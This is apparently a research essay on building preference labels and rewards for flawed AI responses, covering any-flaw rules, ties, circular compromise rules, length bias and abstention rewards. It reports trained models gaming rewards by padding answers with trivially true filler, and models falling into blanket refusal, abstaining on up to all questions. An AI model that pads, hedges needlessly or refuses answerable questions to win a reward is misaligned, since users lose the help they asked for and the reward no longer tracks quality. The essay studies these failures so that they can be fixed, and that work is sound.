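For preference labels, this is more a reason to be wary of adding up points feature by feature than a reason to add vetoes. If A's 4-point lead came from counting its steps, a model could earn a bigger lead by writing more steps. Such padding would be less likely to help if a rater judged the guide as a whole. The experiments so far neither support an automatic loss nor count against it, so the case for one rests on the harm that a flaw like the overwritten database would do. A reasonable policy is to keep a short list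 of fatal flaws that decide the comparison, tell raters about every other confirmed flaw, and ask them which response is better overall.

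## Comparing two responses that are both flawed

The any-flaw rule makes a flawed response lose to a clean one, so it doesn't decide the comparison when objectors have demonstrated a flaw in both. This will happen often with long responses, since most contain an error. If objectors find a flaw in 70% of responses, independently, then they find flaws in both responses in 49% of pairs and in neither in 9%. The rule settles only the other 42%. If better objectors find a flaw in 90% of responses, it settles only 18%.

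The gap also lets someone defend a bad response by finding any flaw in its rival. Suppose response A, the twelve-step database guide, has the restore command that overwrites the live database, and its rival, response C, is another complete guide. An objector demonstrates A's flaw, so A is about to lose. Its defender then finds a typo in C. Both responses now have a demonstrated flaw, so the rule no longer applies, even though A's flaw loses data and C's is only a typo.

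Anyone who adopts the any-flaw rule needs a second rule for pairs in which both responses are flawed, and the second rule may decide more comparisons than the first.

### Five ways to settle one pair

Suppose the two guides have less dramatic flaws. Raters who ignore the flaws score A at 8 points for helpfulness and C at 6. A's only flaw is the backup script that fails on a space, a grade 3 flaw with a 5-point deduction on the scale used earlier. C has four wrong dates in its background section, each a grade 2 flaw that deducts 1 point.

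| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| Fall back on overall preference, ignoring the flaws | A wins by 2 |
| Compare the worst flaw in each | C wins, with grade 2 against grade 3 |
| Add up the weighted flaws | A wins by 1 (3 points against 2) |
| Record a tie | Neither wins |
| Discard the pair | No label |

The effect of training a reward model on raters' overall preferences depends on what the raters know. If nobody tells them about the flaws, their labels train the model to ignore what the objectors proved. If they do know, their labels can reflect how serious the flaws are, and they could reasonably prefer either guide here.

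Choices between nearly equal responses are unstable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. When the models scored the answers separately, the two answers in a pair typically differed by less than 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, yet the models usually still picked a winner. Both models are small and old, the pairs were deliberately close, and some reversals may have come from shuffling the order of the answers. Random reversals mostly cancel out over many pairs, but if raters who can't decide tend to pick the longer response, the reward model will learn to favour length.

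**Letting the worst flaw decide** teaches the reward model to rank responses by severity, and it gives the right answer when one guide has a typo and following the other destroys data. But it ignores helpfulness, so a superb guide with one wrong date would lose to a poor guide with a typo. The any-flaw rule has the same problem. Developers can avoid it by letting the worst flaw decide only when one response has a fatal flaw and the other doesn't.

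Weighting each flaw and adding up the penalties trains the reward model to weigh flaws against merits, but the result for this pair depends on a small difference in the number of wrong dates. C would tie with A if it had three wrong dates and would win if it had two.

An ordinary label records A's one-point win exactly as it would record a twenty-point win. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kept more of this information by asking annotators how much better the winner was, on a scale from 1 (slightly) to 3 (much). One of their training methods multiplies the usual loss by that number, m:

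loss = −m × log σ(winner's score − loser's score)

A training loss that gave close comparisons less influence scored 92.7 on a standard test of reward models, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary loss. Developers who weight flaws could get a similar effect by weighting each comparison by the margin between the two responses.

### What a tie teaches

The Bradley–Terry model expects a winner, so a tie needs special treatment. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts each tie as half a vote for both sides. If d is the difference between the two scores, a pair whose label is an even split has the loss

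−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. Training on a tie therefore pulls the scores together. *Reward Lightning* (2026) gets a similar effect by adding ties to the model as a third possible outcome. It explains that the plain Bradley–Terry model often gives tied pairs quite different scores.

Moving a reward model's scores for two guides closer together is right only if the guides are equally good. If one has a typo and the other overwrites the database, the model would wrongly learn that they are equally good.

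In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train reward models for AI-generated video. Their annotators mark each video as a pass or a fail on qualities such as whether bodies look deformed. The researchers treat two passes as a tie but never two fails, because one failed video may be much more deformed than the other. They argue that recording two fails as a tie would make the reward model worse at telling videos apart.

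The same caution applies to two flaws with the same grade. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, also found that GPT-5 often gave two responses the same score. GPT-5 could score responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When Landesberg showed it both responses and asked which was better, only 3.9% of its answers were ties.

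Many of those extra verdicts were correct. Among 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the real difference was small to 94.1% when it was large. This fits Yagubyan's results, since a judge can detect large differences that coarse scores miss and still be unreliable on close pairs. A scale with four severity grades will miss even more of them than one with 20 values. If the worst flaws in two responses have the same grade, it seems better to ask a grader directly which is worse, and to record a tie only if repeated answers are split.

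### What discarding a pair costs

Discarding a pair in which both responses are flawed is the safest choice for that pair, because the reward model learns nothing false from it. But if every such pair is discarded, the training data will contain flawed responses only alongside clean ones, and no label will directly compare a typo with a destructive command. A reward model needs such comparisons if most of the long responses it later scores have some flaw. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* says that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, a reward model may learn about formatting or refusals but not about subtle truthfulness.

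When both responses are flawed, developers can sometimes add a better one. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, did this for NADA, a dataset for training models to answer in line with Islamic ethical and legal traditions. When experts found a model's answer unacceptable, they could write a good answer or edit an existing one, and the researchers paired the expert's answer with the rejected one. Two bad answers therefore gave two useful labels instead of none. In 91% of the dataset's 5,386 pairs, the preferred answer came from an expert.

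This takes a lot of expert time, since seven experts spent about a year on NADA. But repairing a local flaw can take much less work than writing an answer. Someone could correct the database name in A's restore command and pair the repaired guide with the original. The two guides would differ by one word, so the reward model could learn from the label exactly what was wrong.

### How guidelines handle two failures

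To evaluate the trained models, Sencar and colleagues had three senior scholars choose from four labels: A is better, B is better, Tie and Both Fail. Tie means that the responses are of comparably high quality. Both Fail means that neither adequately answers the question, or that both have significant errors that make them unsuitable. Under the guidelines, scholars should not use either of these two labels in place of the other.

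They also list critical errors that "typically outweigh" a response's other merits:

- fabricated religious or cultural citations;
- invented quotations from real people;
- made-up references;
- scientific studies that don't exist;
- fabricated statistics.

A response with a serious flaw should generally lose to a similarly strong response without one. If both have a serious flaw, Both Fail is appropriate. Minor stylistic differences generally shouldn't decide the comparison. This is close to a threshold rule, because two responses with only small flaws still get an ordinary comparison.

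The scholars chose Both Fail in 14.4% to 18.8% of their judgements, depending on which models they were comparing, but they disagreed about when to use it. In one comparison, one scholar chose it for 29.3% of pairs and another for 0.7%. Their overall agreement on the four labels, corrected for chance, was only 0.14. The list of critical errors is fairly specific, but the requirement that an answer "adequately" address the question is not, and I suspect that requirement caused much of the disagreement.

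*HelpSteer2-Preference*, an older dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, required annotators to prefer one response, at least slightly, because the researchers wanted them to look harder for differences. Annotators could choose "Neither response is valid" only for what the guidelines call "egregious issues". When both responses could be better but neither has a critical error, annotators should still pick one. The guidelines also rank a response that follows only some of the instructions above one that follows none.

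In their example of a pair with no valid response, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it's 1 pm in San Francisco. One response gives 8 pm and the other 10 pm. The correct answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on the season. The second response is two hours closer, but it's no more useful to someone who wants to phone Singapore.

Forcing a choice didn't get rid of ties. In 22% of samples, the annotators' preferences averaged roughly zero, and the researchers left those samples out of training. They also excluded every "neither" label. Fewer than 10% of samples had fewer than three usable annotations, but annotations could be missing because of a "neither" label or a skipped task, so the figure doesn't show how often annotators chose "neither".

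*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor, which has over 40,000 samples and keeps the same option. A single "neither" label now removes the whole sample, even if the other annotators had a clear preference. That gives a strict annotator a lot of power. If the NADA scholars had worked under this policy, the strictest one alone would have removed 29.3% of the pairs in the comparison mentioned above. Requiring a second annotator to agree would limit that power.

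*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) also separates ties from failures, but its fourth label, "Both bad / cannot judge", combines two situations that should be handled differently. If both answers are bad, someone can write a better one, but if the annotator can't judge them, the pair needs a different annotator.

### A compromise that goes in a circle

Graders often disagree by one grade, so a developer might not want a one-grade difference in severity to decide a comparison. A compromise that seems sensible is to choose the less severely flawed response if the severities differ by at least two grades, and the more helpful response otherwise.

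Consider three responses to the same prompt, on a scale where severity 0 means a negligible flaw.

| Response | Severity | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 3 |

Y beats X because their flaws differ by only one grade of severity and Y is more helpful. Z beats Y for the same reason. X beats Z, though, because their flaws differ by two grades and X's is less severe. Each verdict looks reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so no response is best.

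The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this kind of rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people gambles in which a slightly smaller prize came with a slightly better chance of winning. Some participants chose the bigger prize when the chances were similar but the better chance when the chances were far apart. This made their choices circular, as when someone picks A over B and B over C, but C over A. Tversky had selected participants who seemed inclined to choose this way, so the experiment shows that people can make circular choices but not how often they do.

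No single score can fit the cycle. Y's score would have to be higher than X's, and Z's higher than Y's, which makes Z's higher than X's. But the third verdict requires X's to be higher than Z's. In terms of differences,

(Y − X) + (Z − Y) + (X − Z) = 0

so the three differences can't all be positive.

If the three comparisons are equally common, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when X, Y and Z all have the same score. The reward model then learns that the responses are equally good, even though all three labels were confident. The result is worse if pairs with similar severities are more common. For example, when the first two comparisons each appear twice as often as the third, the best-fitting scores give Z a 74% chance of beating X. The reward model then scores Z above X even though Z has the most severe flaw, and this was the one comparison that severity was supposed to decide.

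OpenAI's 2022 instructions to raters have the same structure, since they let a much more helpful response win if it is only slightly less truthful. If "much more helpful" means at least two points higher and "slightly less truthful" means one grade lower, we can double the helpfulness scores in the table and Y still beats X, Z still beats Y and X still beats Z.

The cycle arises because the rule depends on the gap between two responses. Developers can prevent it by assessing each response on its own before comparing them. With a fixed cut-off at severity 2, Z loses to both of the others and Y beats X, so the order is Y, X, Z. Subtracting a penalty from each response's helpfulness also gives a consistent order. With a cut-off, however, a one-grade difference sometimes matters, as it does between Y and Z, which fall on opposite sides of it. Developers should therefore put the cut-off where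 graders agree most.

### When objectors search only one response

So far we have assumed that flaws in either response are equally likely to be found. But an objector might search only the response that is winning, or the one whose commands are easiest to run. The other response may then have no demonstrated flaw only because nobody checked it.

Suppose A and C are equally good, and each hour spent searching either one has a 50% chance of finding a flaw. Objectors spend four hours on A and one hour on C. They find a flaw in A 93.75% of the time and in C 50% of the time. Under the any-flaw rule, A loses 46.9% of comparisons and wins 3.1%, so it loses fifteen times as often as it wins. The reward model learns to give low scores to whatever attracted the objectors' attention.

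The other rules have this problem too, because a longer search finds more flaws to add up and is more likely to find a severe one.

The obvious remedy is to search both responses equally hard, with the same tools and the same number of checkers, who shouldn't know which models wrote the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* partly does this. Before ranking two responses, annotators fill in the same checklist for each, including whether it contains incorrect information, leaves out key information or misses a requirement. They also have to explain each response's helpfulness score without mentioning the other response. However, they could still spend much longer checking one response than the other.

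Checking both responses equally thoroughly is a better standard than spending equal time on each, because an hour is plenty for three sentences but may not be enough to test twelve steps. For example, a reviewer could run every command and look up every factual claim in both responses.

Giving C the same four hours of searching as A raises the total from five hours to eight. The any-flaw rule would also decide fewer comparisons, because objectors would now find flaws in both guides 88% of the time. Each guide would win about 6% of comparisons, which is fair, but the rest would need one of the other options.

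Developers can save time by searching one response for flaws, chosen at random, and searching the other only if they find a flaw that could change the verdict. If they find one in 20% of pairs, they average 1.2 searches per pair instead of two. They will miss some flaws in the unsearched responses, but the random choice spreads those misses evenly between the two sides.

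## Keeping the rule from rewarding short and hedged answers

Even if objectors search two responses equally well, they will usually find more errors in the longer one, because it makes more claims. If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with n claims is flawless with probability

(1 − e)^n

Suppose 2% of a model's claims are wrong and 0.1% are fatally wrong, like the restore command that overwrites the live database.

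| Claims in the response | Chance of no flaw | Chance of no fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| 30 | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| 50 | 36.4% | 95.1% |

A response with 50 claims would need an error rate of 0.4% per claim to be flawless as often as a response with 10 claims and an error rate of 2%.

When a 30-claim response is paired with a 10-claim response by the same model, the any-flaw rule decides 47% of pairs, and the shorter response wins 79% of those, although its claims are no more accurate. If only fatal flaws count, the rule decides only 4% of pairs, and the shorter response still wins about three quarters of those. Raising the threshold therefore removes most of the bias by making the rule decide fewer pairs.

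Real errors aren't independent. A model that confuses two versions of the database software may get five commands wrong at once, so more long responses will be free of errors than the formula predicts. This reduces the bias against long responses but doesn't reverse it.

### When a claim is worth adding

Suppose a right claim earns v points, a wrong one costs c points, and the model has a probability p of being right. Adding the claim gains p × v − (1 − p) × c on average, so the model should add it when

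p > c / (c + v)

Suppose a correct claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses the penalty set by the weighted rule. The model should then state the software's release year if it is more than 50% sure (a penalty of 1), include a backup script if it is more than 83% sure the script works (a penalty of 5), and include a restore command only if it is more than 96% sure (a penalty of 25). Those seem like sensible standards. If correct content earns nothing, v is 0 and the threshold is 100%, so the model should leave out everything it isn't certain of.

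Under the any-flaw rule, the penalty for an error also depends on what else the response contains. Suppose each correct claim earns 1 point and a response loses 10 points if it has any errors, however many. Another wrong claim adds no penalty if the response already has an error. If the response so far has a 90% chance of being free of errors, a wrong claim lowers the score by 9 points on average, so the model needs 90% confidence to add it. If that chance is only 10%, a wrong claim lowers the score by 1 point on average, and 50% confidence is enough. The rule therefore encourages a model to be very cautious in short answers, but gives it little reason to avoid more errors in a long answer that probably already contains one.

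In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. The prompt would ask it to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and explain that a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A mistake would lose 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The paper points out that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it knows its true chance of being right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that if the penalty is fixed and the prompt doesn't mention it, training gives the model one threshold for everything. That would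 be a problem for the database guide, which needs a much higher threshold for the restore command than for the release year.

Most tests of language models favor guessing over hedging. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guessed would outscore an otherwise identical one that gave that answer when uncertain. An any-flaw rule would overcorrect by favoring responses that make no claims, since they can't contain false ones.

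### Hedged claims

A model can also lower its risk by making a claim vaguer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If a model is 80% sure of the exact date and 98% sure of the season, the season is the safer answer under the any-flaw rule. But if the right date earns 1 point, the right season earns 0.2 and a mistake loses 1 point, the date averages 0.6 points and the season only 0.18.

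If the model's confidence is only 30% for the date and 90% for the season, the date is worth −0.4 and the season 0.08, so the vague answer is better. Hedging is a fault only when the answer is vaguer than the model's confidence warrants. The any-flaw rule rewards the vague answer whether or not the hedging is warranted. The rule isn't the only cause of needless hedging, since InstructGPT learned to hedge without it.

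### Training with a reward that any error removes

These calculations suggest that a model trained under an any-flaw rule would write very little. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model under a similar rule and got a much better result. They collected real chatbot requests that called for facts and saved up to ten relevant web pages for each. Training then worked as follows.

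1. The model writes eight responses to a request.
2. For each response, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
3. Another model, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages and the whole response and looks for contradictions.
4. The response gets a reward of 1 if the checker finds none and 0 if it finds any.
5. GRPO reinforces the responses that scored above the group's average.

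The checker's instructions say that leaving something out isn't an error, and a claim that the passages don't mention also passes. Nothing in this reward discourages a short answer. The protection comes from a second term in the training objective:

reward − β × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. The larger β is, the larger the penalty for a given divergence.

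The researchers compared this method with four others. Two trained on responses chosen in advance: one copied the most factual of eight responses, and the other learned from pairs in which one response was much more factual and the lengths differed by less than 10%. The other two used reinforcement learning, with either a judge's score for general quality or a graded factuality reward based on the share of a response's claims that were correct. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

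| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Copying the most factual response | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Pairs of similar length | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Judge's quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded factuality reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
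| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

AlpacaEval, one of the ten general tests, uses a language model to judge answers to everyday requests. The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors the most and left the AlpacaEval score nearly unchanged, while the graded reward lowered it by 12.5 points.

The trained model wrote less, mostly by leaving out wrong claims. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Training removed about 16 wrong claims per biography but left about five, so a thorough objector could presumably still demonstrate a flaw in most biographies.

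On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the time after training. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 2 fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones. When forced to guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, about the same as before training (20.2%), so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

The graded reward did worse because it rewarded padding. A response with eight correct claims out of ten scores 0.8, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.9. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the model trained on this reward wrote irrelevant facts and broad, trivially true statements. Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding obvious truths to a flawed response does not raise its score.

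An all-or-nothing reward wasn't enough by itself, though. When the researchers turned the graded score into a pass or fail at 0.5, the model's general answers still got worse. They attribute their method's success to combining an all-or-nothing reward with a check of the response as a whole.

### How much the result depends on staying close to the original model

The same all-or-nothing reward made a model write very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001). The answers contained few errors, but the model's AlpacaEval score fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

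A weak penalty can do little to stop a model from switching to very short answers. Suppose such answers make up 1% of what the original model writes. A model that wrote only those would have a KL divergence from the original of log 100, or about 4.6. The penalty would be 0.0046 points of reward at the weaker setting and 0.0138 at the stronger one. If the switch made one more response in a hundred pass the check, the average reward would rise by 0.01, which is more than the weaker penalty but less than the stronger one. Shortening answers will often raise the pass rate by far more than that, so even the stronger penalty isn't guaranteed to prevent the switch.

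Oddly, the researchers list a setting of 0.001 for their main Qwen3-8B run, whose answers kept their content, and 0.003 for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, so the safe value may depend on the model. They also stopped training if the model's score fell more than 10% on any general test, which partly explains why the AlpacaEval score barely changed.

This is the best evidence here that an any-flaw rule needn't ruin a model's answers, but it concerns a reward that scores single responses rather than comparing two. The all-or-nothing reward doesn't use a reward model trained on preference labels, which could learn that short answers are good in general. It also counts only factual contradictions that the checker finds, so it ignores typos. Chen, Asai and colleagues didn't build preference pairs from it because they thought all-or-nothing scores would make generating them inefficient.

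### When a model learns to give up

The all-or-nothing reward gave "I don't know" the same score as a right answer. Many other methods score it between a right answer and a wrong one, for example with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. By the threshold formula, a model should then answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, but in practice it may stop answering altogether.

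Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trace this to how GRPO compares responses. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight responses to a hard question are wrong (reward −1) and two are "I don't know" (reward 0), the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each abstention then gets a training signal of +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

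Lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.9 doesn't help in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions. The gap between the two rewards becomes a tenth as large, but so does the standard deviation it is divided by, so training favours abstaining as much as before. The same is true of any reward for abstaining that is even slightly higher than the reward for being wrong.

Early in training, such groups are the most common kind that affects abstention, so the model learns to abstain before it has had much chance to find right answers. If it abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and the model stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap", and in one of their runs the model quickly reached 100% abstention.

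Their method changes the reward for each question. If at least one response in the group is right, the model evidently can answer, so abstaining gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining gets +1. In the first stage of training, they use this scheme on half the questions and reward only right answers on the other half, so that the model explores what it knows. They then apply the scheme to all the data. When they rewarded only right answers on every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining completely and never started again.

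These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones per 100 questions than fixed rewards did. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For medical questions, where a mistake may do much more harm than that, the more cautious fixed-reward model could be better.

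The trap may also explain a result from Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, giving it 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned 0, the model answered 49.3% of the questions correctly. When abstaining earned 0.05 points, it abstained on 99.9% of the questions.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the model's starting point. When the researchers first taught the model to search using 5,000 worked examples, it refused only 23.9% of the questions, even when abstaining earned 0.2 points. They got better results still by basing the abstention reward on how often an earlier version of the model got each question right, and adjusting the reward when the model refused too often. At the best setting, the model answered 52.9% of all questions correctly, compared with 48.8%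 under the fixed reward of 0.2, and the answers it gave were also slightly more accurate.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that the right reward for abstaining also varies between models. They scored a wrong answer −1 and raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.3. On medical exam questions, a small Granite model abstained 0%, 78% and 100% of the time at those three settings, while Qwen3-4B abstained 0%, 16% and 41% of the time. They tested on only about 100 questions, but the differences between the models are too large to be noise.

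A developer therefore can't set one reward for "I don't know" that works for every model. Abstention rewards are also a poor fit for long responses like the database guide. Someone who isn't sure of the restore command should still explain the backup. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories "right", "wrong" and "abstained" are too coarse for open-ended answers.

### When content earns too much

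Rewarding content to prevent short answers can go badly, as both *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Eat Your Precision* show. For the latter, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, typically rewarding an answer for the weighted share of a checklist that it covered. The checklists mostly described what an answer should include, and only 8.6% of the criteria in the full dataset described something to avoid.

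Their own reward also includes precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. To judge whether a sentence is necessary, they give each checklist item one point of credit and divide it equally among the sentences that help to meet it. If five sentences repeat the same advice, each gets 0.2. A language model then sets a cut-off, and sentences below it count as unnecessary. The reward combines precision P with coverage R:

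reward = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, which stays low if either number is low. An answer of three correct and necessary sentences that covers 10% of the checklist has 100% precision but scores 18%. A padded answer with full coverage and 25% precision scores 40%. An ordinary average would give these answers 55% and 62.5%.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the original model's answer | Length relative to original |
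|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1.0 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Coverage, with "be necessary" and "be correct" added to the checklist | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| Coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

Rewarding coverage alone made the answers almost four times as long and nearly halved their precision. Adding two general criteria to the checklist barely helped, presumably because the criteria that rewarded more content outweighed them. Rewarding coverage and precision together prevented most of the padding while keeping most of the extra coverage.

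For the "overall preference" reward, a judge decided whether the new answer was better than the original model's, considering coverage, necessity and correctness. The model trained on this reward did almost as well on the preference measure, though that is unsurprising because it was trained to win such comparisons.

None of these rewards distinguishes a serious error from a small one. In a 50-sentence guide, a restore command that destroys the database lowers precision by two percentage points, the same as a wrong release year.

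### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, offer the cleanest comparison, because they added safeguards one at a time. Their full reward for a response with F correct claims out of T is

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

The first term measures precision, but adding 1 to the bottom also makes very short answers less attractive. One correct claim scores only 0.5, while 50 correct claims score 0.98. The second term rewards detail, with a smaller gain for each further claim. Averaged over six sets of questions, the results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

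| Reward | Claims that were correct | Correct claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

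Rewarding correct content made the answers worse unless something else kept them relevant. The model rewarded for precision and detail gave the most accurate answers in the table but lost the most comparisons, because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed facts about immigration law.

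**Adding a comparison with the original model's answer** fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 percentage points. The graded reward that lowered AlpacaEval scores so much in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* seems to have lacked this comparison, so its poor result doesn't show that graded rewards always fail. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines a factual checklist with a general preference score, and it penalizes excessive length.

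**Matching lengths** has weaker support. The more factual response in a pair is often shorter because it leaves out false statements, so a model trained on such pairs can learn to write less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore used only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 10%. The trained model's answers contained slightly more correct claims than the original's, but won only 37.8% of comparisons. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, similar matching lowered the AlpacaEval score by less than two points, but it also reduced errors much less than the all-or-nothing reward did. Matching lengths does nothing about hedging, because a vague response can be as long as a specific one.

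A coverage requirement works if the reward also penalizes unnecessary and incorrect content; otherwise it encourages padding. A tuned abstention reward works for short questions if it varies with what the model can answer. Keeping the trained model close to the original helped with the all-or-nothing reward, but how strongly to constrain it has to be found by trial, and if the original model already hedges, the constraint would tend to preserve that hedging.

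This evidence comes from small models, and language models judged nearly all of the results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did not have humans check their findings, and they warn that training may have tuned the model to the particular fact-checker they used.

In these experiments, the most useful safeguard was to keep asking which answer is better overall. A threshold rule keeps that question for every pair without a fatal flaw.

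When a fatal flaw does decide a pair, developers can borrow the idea of a coverage requirement. Suppose the guide overwrites the database and the other response is B, which is vague and only three sentences long. Labeling B as better trains the reward model to score the destructive guide lower, but it may also train the model to treat three sentences as enough. Ranking a repaired copy of the guide above the original, as suggested earlier, doesn't reward brevity, because the two are almost equally long. Developers could also rank the repaired copy above B, to train the model to reward correct detail. None of these studies tested such a set of labels.

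Developers can also check for the bias by counting how often the shorter response wins when a flaw decides the comparison. In the example with 10 and 30 claims, the shorter response won 79% of those comparisons, even though both responses were equally accurate per claim. A figure like that would be a reason to raise the threshold or add more pairs in which a long response beats a short one.

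## Testing an override on real labels

A team that already has preference labels can test a rule about flaws without hiring anyone to compare the responses again. It applies the rule to the old labels, finds the ones that change, and asks experts whether the changes are improvements. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) applied such an override to clinicians' labels in *Preferred, Not Safer* but did not check whether the new labels were better.

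### What clinicians chose and how they scored it

The labels come from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians compare medical answers from language models without knowing which model wrote them. More than 736 clinicians made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models. They also scored answers on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness:

- +2 for strong performance
- +1 for a generally good answer with minor issues
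- 0 for an answer of mixed quality
- −1 for notable issues that could mislead
- −2 for a severe failure, such as dangerous advice

The researchers count −1 and below as a failure.

In 5,168 comparisons, the same clinician chose between the two answers and scored them. The chosen answer scored lower than the rejected one for accuracy in 2.1% of comparisons and for harmlessness in 4.0%. It scored no better in 39.0% for accuracy and 46.0% for harmlessness, so the two answers tied in 36.9% and 42.0% respectively.

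Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety, but these figures are fairly reassuring. If two answers are equally safe, a clinician ought to choose between them on other grounds, so a tie doesn't count against the choice. Clinicians rarely chose an answer that they themselves considered less accurate (2.1%). But a clinician who overlooked a wrong dose when choosing would also have overlooked it when scoring, so clinicians may have chosen less accurate answers by mistake much more often.

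The results on length are more worrying. Long answers failed on accuracy 49.6% of the time and on harmlessness 49.7%, compared with 24.1% and 22.6% for short answers. Yet the answers clinicians chose were systematically longer than the ones they rejected. The questions could explain part of the difference in failure rates, because long case descriptions also had more failures than short ones and may have drawn longer answers. The figures don't show that the longer of two answers to the same question is usually worse.

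The researchers also tested how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 against 0.551 on a measure of fit called pseudo-R²). All the features together reached only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily. The paper calls length, clarity and completeness "surface" features, but that label doesn't seem to fit completeness, since an answer that leaves out when to call an ambulance has a serious defect.

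### Flipping a label on any difference

The override flips a label whenever the rejected answer scored higher than the chosen one on accuracy or harmlessness. If every label contradicted by the accuracy scores was also contradicted by the harmlessness scores, the override changes 4.0% of the 5,168 labels with complete ratings, or about 210. If no label was contradicted by both, it changes 6.1% (4.0% + 2.1%), or about 315.

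Taken literally, the rule makes no distinction between these three cases:

| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Override on any difference | Override only if the chosen answer failed and the other didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | Flips | Label stands |
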